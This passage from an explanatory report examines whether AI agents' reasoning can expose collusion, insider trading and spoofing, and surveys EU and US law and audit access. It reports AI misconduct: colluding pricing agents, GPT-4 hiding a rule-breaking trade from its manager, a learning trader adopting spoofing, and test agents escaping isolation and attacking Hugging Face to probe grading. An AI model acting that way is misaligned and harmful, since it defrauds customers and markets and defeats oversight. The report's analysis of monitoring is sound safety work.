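| GPT-5 | 0.271 | 0.594 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.341 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.304 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.548 | 0.443 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.585 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.684 | 0.345 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.573 | 0.325 |

GPT-5 had the best match and the second-highest collusion score. The table shows no pattern of higher collusion scores going with worse matches, so unfaithful reasoning does not appear to be a sign of collusion. Lee and Park conclude that reading the chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard against collusion between pricing agents.

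### False reports and truthful reasoning

The two experiments involve different kinds of misconduct. GPT-4 broke a rule it knew about, and its private reasoning contradicted what it told its manager. A pricing agent can cause harm without breaking any rule in its instructions or saying anything false. Suppose it writes:

"My two rivals charged 1.90 last round. If I cut my price to 1.70, I will sell more this round, but they will probably cut their prices too and we will all earn less. I will stay at 1.90."

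Every sentence may be true, and the reasoning may be exactly what led to the price. The agent has nothing to admit, so a monitor looking for lies or plans to break rules would find neither. The harm comes from three firms reasoning this way at once, and customers pay 1.90 instead of about 1.37. To see the harm, an investigator needs all three firms' prices and an estimate of the competitive price.

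Lee and Park measured whether reasoning matched behaviour but did not test whether a monitor could pick out the collusive runs, so their results do not show that monitoring would fail. In a separate analysis of the two-firm markets, they classified each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording, and each price by whether it was below or above the rival's last price. Wording and prices matched best for the two Claude models. Lee and Park accept that a regulator could identify coordination from such reasoning alone, although nothing would prompt the regulator to look. A monitor could therefore flag the example above if it were instructed to look for firms that keep prices high to avoid a price war.

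Flagging pricing agents that expect competitors to match a price cut might also flag many innocent firms, because that expectation is ordinary business sense. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) treats the agents' chains of thought as suggestive rather than as explanations of how they coordinate. It adds that nobody can verify how human executives coordinate either, so the authorities look at what firms do.

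### How strong is the evidence from GPT-5?

The match in the three-firm market is a weak measure of faithfulness. Each firm received both rivals' prices and instructions to reason step by step, so almost any reasoning would mention both rivals at least a few times in 300 rounds. In Lee and Park's example runs, all six links appeared in the reasoning of both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six also appeared in GPT-5's prices, but only one appeared in Sonnet's.

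Sonnet's low match may even be a result of successful collusion. In one run, its prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. If every firm charges 1.95 in every round, past prices cannot improve anyone's predictions, so the statistical test finds no links. But each firm may be keeping its price high because it expects the others to respond to a cut. GPT-5's firms had a price war partway through a similar run and then recovered, so the test had far more price movement to detect.

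A statistical link also isn't necessarily causal. Lee and Park argue that hidden causes are unlikely in their simulation because they recorded everything the agents saw. But they tested the three firms two at a time. Suppose A and B both follow C's price, and B reacts one round later than A. A's past prices would then help predict B's next price even if B ignored A. A counterfactual test would show whether changing A's price changes B's.

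Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent with its formula. For the GPT-5 run in which all six links appear in both maps, the formula gives a match of 1, but the paper reports 0.682. The same discrepancy occurs in five of GPT-5's six runs, so its average should be at least 0.83, not 0.594. GPT-5 would still rank first, but these errors make the reported differences between models hard to interpret.

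Each model had only six runs in the three-firm market. GPT-5's scores varied widely under the plain instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.45 across three runs. A rough 95% range for its average over all six runs is −0.06 to 0.60, which includes the competitive level.

The two-firm market provides better evidence that GPT-5 kept its profits high, with ten runs and an average score of 0.561. However, the profits that Lee and Park used as benchmarks do not fit their description of the market. They give a firm's share of customers as a function of the price p, which with two firms charging the same price is

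share = e^((2 − p)/0.25) ÷ (1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25))

Multiplying this share by the margin, p − 1, gives the profit. At the competitive price of about 1.47, the profit is about 0.223, but the paper gives 0.183. At the monopoly price of about 1.92, it is about 0.337 instead of 0.316. A firm earning the competitive profit would therefore score 0.30 instead of 0, and one earning the monopoly profit would score 1.16. This would explain why some rounds score as much as 1.161 on a scale that should end at 1. The corrected averages are lower:

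| Model, two-firm market | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.978 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 0.561 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.370 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.181 | −0.14 |

GPT-5 and Sonnet still earned clearly more than the competitive profit. Haiku was barely above it, and Mistral fell below it.

For the two-firm case, Lee and Park also measured faithfulness in a different way. They had a language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, read each round's reasoning and list every claim that one thing affects another, such as a rival's price affecting the firm's own. They then compared those claims with links found in the data. GPT-5 again scored highest, at 0.937 out of 1.

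Lee and Park checked the extractor by hand on 40 pieces of reasoning. It listed 119 claims correctly, added 18 that were wrong and missed nine. In 13 of the 18 errors it picked the wrong cause, for instance by attributing an effect of the firm's own price to the competitor's. This is a serious mistake in a study of whether firms respond to each other. A claim counted if it appeared in at least five of 300 rounds, so an error that recurred in 2% of rounds could create a link. When Lee and Park required a claim to appear in 20% of rounds, GPT-5's faithfulness fell to 0.765, slightly below Qwen-2.5 14B's 0.777.

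The comparison covered the firm's own price, its rival's price, its own sales and its own profit. It left out long-term strategy and fear of a price war, the parts of the reasoning most likely to reveal collusion, because neither can be measured from prices and sales. Lower prices increase sales in this market by design, so a model can match several links just by describing how the market works.

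The study therefore gives good evidence that two leading 2025 models can keep profits above the competitive level, but only limited evidence that their reasoning was faithful while doing so.

### Plans and conduct

Sellers' reasoning can reveal attempts to coordinate that their prices do not. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metal market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. The sellers valued each lot at $80 and the buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Another language model read the sellers' private plans and scored them for signs of coordination. When the sellers could not message each other, their asking prices did not stay above the competitive level after the first ten rounds, but their plans still showed some intention to cooperate.

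Pressure had a strong effect on these sellers too. Their average trade price was $90.52 when they could send messages, and it fell to $86.24 when the researchers warned them that an overseer was reading them. But when the chief executive also threatened to decommission sellers with low margins, the average was $96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone.

A firm may also plan to punish a competitor but never do so. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 scores 1, a full match. A rival that only maximises its profit in the current round would still follow part of the way, scoring 0.29 to 0.44, which is another reason not to treat prices that move together as a sign of collusion.

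GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it matched a 10% price cut in full, with a score of 1.01. Several open models wrote about them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate. A monitor that flagged every mention of a price war would have caught both GPT-5.2 and agents that never carried out their threats. Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

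Outcome data had a similar weakness. Tran and Yu trained small language models against different rivals, then paired each one with a copy of itself. One pair earned 1.50 times the competitive profit and another earned 1.49 times. In the first pair, a firm gained by cutting its price 10% because its partner did not respond. In the second, the partner matched the cut and the firm lost money. Neither the prices nor the profits showed that only the second pair deterred price cuts. The result was fragile, since only four of the nine training runs against the second pair's type of rival produced a pair that did so.

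Researchers can also change an agent's reasoning to see how its behavior changes. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer implanted worries about price wars in pricing agents' reasoning, and prices were significantly higher afterwards. This is better evidence that such thoughts affect prices than a correlation between the two would be.

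### Testing what the reasoning adds

A direct way to settle whether reasoning adds to outcome data would be to give investigators cases with known answers, some with the reasoning and some without. Suppose there are 200 trading sessions, half of them involving misconduct. One group of investigators sees the orders, profits and reports, while a second group also sees the reasoning. With invented figures, the results might be:

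| What the investigators see | Guilty sessions caught, out of 100 | Honest sessions flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and reports | 60 | 5 |
| The same, plus reasoning that helps | 85 | 5 |
| The same, plus reasoning that only raises suspicion | 85 | 30 |

In the second row, seeing the reasoning helps investigators catch 25 more guilty sessions without accusing more honest traders. The third row is harder to interpret, because investigators who saw only outcomes might also catch 85 guilty sessions if they were willing to flag 30 honest ones.

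For insider trading, some of the honest sessions should give the model both a tip and a good public reason to buy the same shares. The researchers could rerun each session without the tip to see whether the tip caused the trade. The investigators should not know which sessions contain a tip, although the classifier that Onyame and colleagues used had that information.

For pricing, the researchers could use Tran and Yu's forced price cuts to identify which firms punish competitors. The test should include markets where prices are high because costs have risen, agents that write about price wars but never start one, and models trained to avoid being flagged by a monitor.

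A third group of investigators should receive reasoning from a different session in which the model took the same actions. If that reasoning helped them just as much, the benefit would not come from what reasoning reveals about the session they were judging.

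## What law requires and what auditors can check

In these simulations, researchers could see every price and every line of reasoning. A refused loan applicant sees only what the lender tells her, and a regulator sees only what the lender must record or hand over. Lenders in Europe and the United States must already give applicants reasons, and the law mostly requires those reasons to be true, but outsiders have a much harder time checking whether they are.

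### A phone contract in Vienna

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her too great a risk.

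The company told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. It also gave her a score that, according to the Vienna court handling the case, indicated very good credit, even though the decision had gone against her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

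The EU Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the system had used. The company could not meet this duty by sending her a complex formula or describing every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible. It also could not refuse on the grounds that the system was complicated.

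The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be faithful and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK the extent to which different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual that mentioned only an applicant's income would probably fall short if the lender had also used her postcode, because she could not tell that the lender had used it.

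The Vienna court had also asked whether the information given to CK must be enough for her to verify that the decision was really based on it. The Court's answer entitles her to a true explanation but does not spell out any right to what she would need to test it. She can check her personal data for mistakes, but she may need a regulator or a court to check the explanation.

This right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a clerk sign each refusal. The Court had already made this harder in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

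### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of an AI system. Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, someone significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, so a lender that bought its model would need enough information from the seller to do so.

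Article 86 clearly requires an intelligible explanation, but it is less clear about whether that explanation must be faithful. A lender could say that a model's score determined the outcome and that the main element was high credit risk, without naming what raised the risk. If courts interpret "meaningful" as they did for the GDPR, that answer would not be enough. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would still govern many fully automated refusals.

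It is also unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. That summer, the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the obligations for this group of high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027.

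However, Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal as delaying Chapter III, which contains the main high-risk rules. If the final delay has the same scope, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could respond that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, which includes credit scoring. Until a court settles this, a cautious lender would answer requests for an explanation.

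### Principal reasons in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be faithful. They must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary is less strict about intelligibility. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against the applicant.

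The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for people who only just qualified, and the other uses the average for all applicants. With invented figures, the two can disagree:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who only just qualified | Average for all applicants |
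|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 90 | 110 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, the applicant is 50 points short on debts and 30 short on credit history, so debts come first. Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on debts and 50 short on credit history, so credit history comes first. According to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with many factors, the choice of method could determine which factors she learns about. Neither list shows which changes would have reversed the decision, and SHAP values don't either.

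The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons easily (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders may not rely on a checklist of sample reasons if the samples do not accurately identify the real ones.

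The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders no longer have the bureau's published interpretation, but the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable advised companies that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue to shape what others expect of them. A lender still takes a legal risk if it picks "high debt" from a checklist when the applicant's postcode caused the refusal.

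| Rule | Must the explanation be faithful? | Must it be intelligible? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, it must describe what the company actually applied | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably, but the wording is less explicit | Yes |
| US Regulation B | Yes, for the principal reasons | Partly, since the lender need not explain how a factor counted |

None of these rules lets a lender assume that a language model's own explanation is good enough. In Young's tests, when a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning left out the hint about 30% of the time. A lender that copied a model's stated reasons into its letters could break Regulation B without intending to mislead applicants.

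### Intent to cancel

Intent matters much more in US spoofing law. The Commodity Exchange Act bans "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Traders cancel honest orders all the time, so intent distinguishes a spoofer from a trader who changed their mind.

Courts can already convict a person who builds a program to spoof. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction under the ban on spoofing. Michael Coscia had used programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the programs to work "like a decoy".

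Suppose a firm instead deployed something like Byrd's learning trader, which was rewarded for profit and appeared to discover spoofing by itself. Its orders might show the same pattern, but investigators would find no request for a decoy. The program's table of estimated rewards might show that cancelling was the most profitable step after a sale. Someone could reasonably call this a plan to cancel, but the program is not a legal person, and perhaps nobody at the firm knew about it.

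Prosecutors could still look for intent in what the firm's staff did later. If staff received repeated warnings about the program and kept it running because it made money, a court might infer that they had adopted its method as their own. The US derivatives regulator also has a broader rule against manipulation and deceit that covers reckless conduct, and it can penalise registered firms that fail to supervise their trading properly. Cases on these grounds depend less on the purpose of the program's trades, but investigators would still have to prove that people had ignored an obvious risk or neglected their duties.

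A language model might write, "I will cancel this order once the price rises." That would be a useful lead, especially if the cancellation followed. But if nobody read it at the time, it is weak evidence of what anyone at the firm intended, and the stated reason may not be the actual reason for the order.

### Misleading effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on an order's effects. Under Article 12, market manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article specifically covers orders and cancellations by trading algorithms. A trader has a defence if it had legitimate reasons for the order and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts.

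A regulator could therefore act against misleading orders from a trading program that learns, without proving that anyone planned them. This seems a better fit for such programs, since other traders lose the same amount whether or not a person asked for the deception.

Large honest orders move prices too. An offer to buy 20,000 shares is misleading only if the trader doesn't want them, so whether the offer was a false signal still depends on purpose. But the regulator can answer much of that question from the program's pattern of cancellations and from simulations that hide its waiting orders, without a theory of the program's goals.

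Intent still matters under the EU's separate directive on criminal penalties for market abuse, which requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation when it is intentional. A firm whose program misled the market by accident could face an administrative fine, but a criminal case would raise some of the same difficulties as in the United States.

Neither approach deals easily with tacit collusion. In both places, a violation of competition law generally requires some agreement or coordination between firms, and high prices alone are not enough. Pricing agents that independently learn to avoid price wars may therefore be acting lawfully.

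### Testing and records for trading algorithms

Under the financial markets law MiFID II and a detailed set of rules, RTS 6, EU trading firms have duties that apply before anyone suspects manipulation. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects national regulators to supervise these firms. The briefing is not binding, but much of it describes legally binding duties.

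Firms must test their algorithms to avoid contributing to disorderly markets or facilitating abusive practices. They must retest after a material change, meaning one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. They must also approve, timestamp and record each such change. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after retraining a machine-learning component.

Learning programs make it difficult to decide when a change is material. Suppose a program updates itself every night and raises its average order size by 1% each time. No single update seems important, but after 70 nights its orders would be about twice as large (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0). ESMA warns firms about small changes that add up like this. A firm could compare each new version with the last one it tested fully, instead of with the previous night's version.

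Capacity tests can also miss manipulation. Firms must show that their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. This protects the market from a program that fails under heavy trading, but a spoofing program could easily pass. To find the kind of manipulation that Mizuta's program learned, a firm would need a simulator in which prices respond to its own program's trades.

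MiFID II requires firms that trade at high frequency to keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations. Related rules require reports of completed trades to identify the algorithm responsible for the investment decision. European regulators therefore have some of the information that academic researchers lack when they try to link suspicious trading to particular algorithms. Regulators can use the identifier to find the right firm, but they would have to ask that firm whether the algorithm learns and what reward its developers used.

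ESMA also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable, because a firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. It holds firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, even when another company supplies the software. But a general understanding could fall well short of a faithful explanation of each trade. For example, a compliance officer might correctly explain that a program predicts short-term price moves without knowing that the program's own orders cause those moves.

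The AI Act does little to fill this gap. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading does not currently count as high-risk under the Act, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year.

### Warnings from financial regulators

Central bankers voiced more concern about trading agents in 2026. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system. In November he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's own assessment that month considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

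US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns a few days after Hall. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he warned self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets. He added that AI developers struggle to make their models explainable and replicable.

These are warnings about what could happen, not findings that AI agents have manipulated real markets. Most firms still appear to keep people involved. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

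That may change. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee an agent's every action. If she is right, regulators will have to rely more on limits set in advance and on records they can examine later. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

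In a 2024 speech quoted in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall argued that a manager who chooses a complex trading program over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that results from the difference. He also wanted every program to have internal limits and an off switch. His approach, which he presented as a personal view, bases responsibility on what the manager chose to use and whether the manager understood it well enough, which avoids the question of the program's intent.

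### What auditors can learn with different access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights, activations and gradients. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

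For the refused loan, the differences might be as follows:

| Question | Queries alone | Logs and written reasoning | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a different postcode have changed the decision? | Yes, the auditor can test this | Only indirectly, by comparing similar applicants | Yes, the auditor can test this |
| Which version of the model refused her? | No | Yes, if the lender recorded it | The auditor can check a stored copy against that record |
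| Did something nobody thought to test affect the decision? | Only by chance | Sometimes, if the model wrote about it | Sometimes |
| Did staff know about the postcode penalty? | No | Possibly, from messages and earlier test results | No |

An auditor could use queries to compare refusal rates between groups, run counterfactual tests and check whether the lender's stated reasons predict the model's decisions. But the number of tests grows quickly when the auditor has to check combinations of factors. A form with 30 yes-or-no entries allows 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Trying all of these on 1,000 applications would take about 4.5 million queries. With gradients, an auditor could estimate the effect of a small change to every entry at once, then use queries to check the most suspicious entries.

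An auditor who can only send queries also has to trust that the lender has connected the right model and not, for example, a version without the postcode penalty. Even the right model could behave differently if it detects a test.

Logs can show what happened in real use, and sometimes why. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

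METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, although the outcome alone could suggest that they were trying to steal the answers. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents from breaking rules to find out how their work will be graded.

To infer a motive from records, investigators can ask what each possible motive would lead an agent to do. An agent looking for answers should move on from files that contain none and use any answers it finds. An agent trying to understand the scoring should keep examining the grading process even when answers are available. Messages written before an action are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, because the agent can't have invented them to fit the result. Messages that other agents acted on are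 even better evidence.

METR's account of the motive is still an inference. Different agents may have had different motives, and an agent may tell others whatever will persuade them to help. Researchers could get stronger evidence by running a sealed copy of the test, explaining the scoring fully to only some of the agents, and comparing how often each group tried to break the rules. If the explanation made no difference, METR's account would look less likely.

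Access to a model's internals can help auditors when the model has written nothing useful. In the hidden-objective audit, descriptions of a model's activations helped some agents discover its aim without searching the training data. White-box access also lets auditors retrain a copy of the model to see whether it has abilities or habits that ordinary questions don't bring out. But failing to find a bad motive inside a network does not prove that none exists.

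### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies object that auditors could expose trade secrets. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument in CK's case, and Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The EU Court of Justice rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

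This lets someone check a secret formula without publishing it, and the GDPR binds regulators' staff to professional secrecy. For AI models, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on a company's premises or run their tests through a controlled connection, without taking a copy of the weights. The applicant would still have to trust the auditor's conclusion. The auditor could make the conclusion easier to trust by publishing the test method and whether the stated reasons passed, but not the formula.

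Cost is a more persuasive objection to examining every system in depth. Some useful tests are cheap. At five cents per run, testing a lender's model on 10,000 pairs of applications would cost $1,000. Specialists who can examine a network's internals cost far more, and their work may produce no clear answer. ESMA accepts that firms with simpler trading algorithms may need less extensive testing, and auditors could apply the same principle. They could start with queries and logs, then ask for access to internals if the stated reasons fail a test or the system could do severe harm.

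Leaving individuals to enforce their rights is also slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The EU Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later, and the Vienna court still had to decide what the company must tell her about a contract worth €10 a month. Few people would pursue a case for that long. A regulator that tested a sample of each large lender's explanations every year could protect many more applicants for each hour of expert time.

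Independence is hardest to secure when the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid awkward questions, and the company can limit the audit to tests it expects to pass. Under RTS 6, a trading firm's own risk managers lead the yearly assessment of its algorithms, internal auditors review it where the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. All of them work for the firm that profits from the algorithms, though they may know the systems better than any outsider.

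Companies can reasonably object that outside auditors will miss things because they don't know the system. Regulators could use the knowledge of both by requiring the firm to run its own tests and then choosing an outside auditor to repeat some of them and add others without warning. Firms could pay for audits through a common fund so that an auditor's income doesn't depend on the approval of the firm it audits. The auditor should also report any request for access that the firm refused, because a clean result means much less if the firm decided which records the auditor could see.
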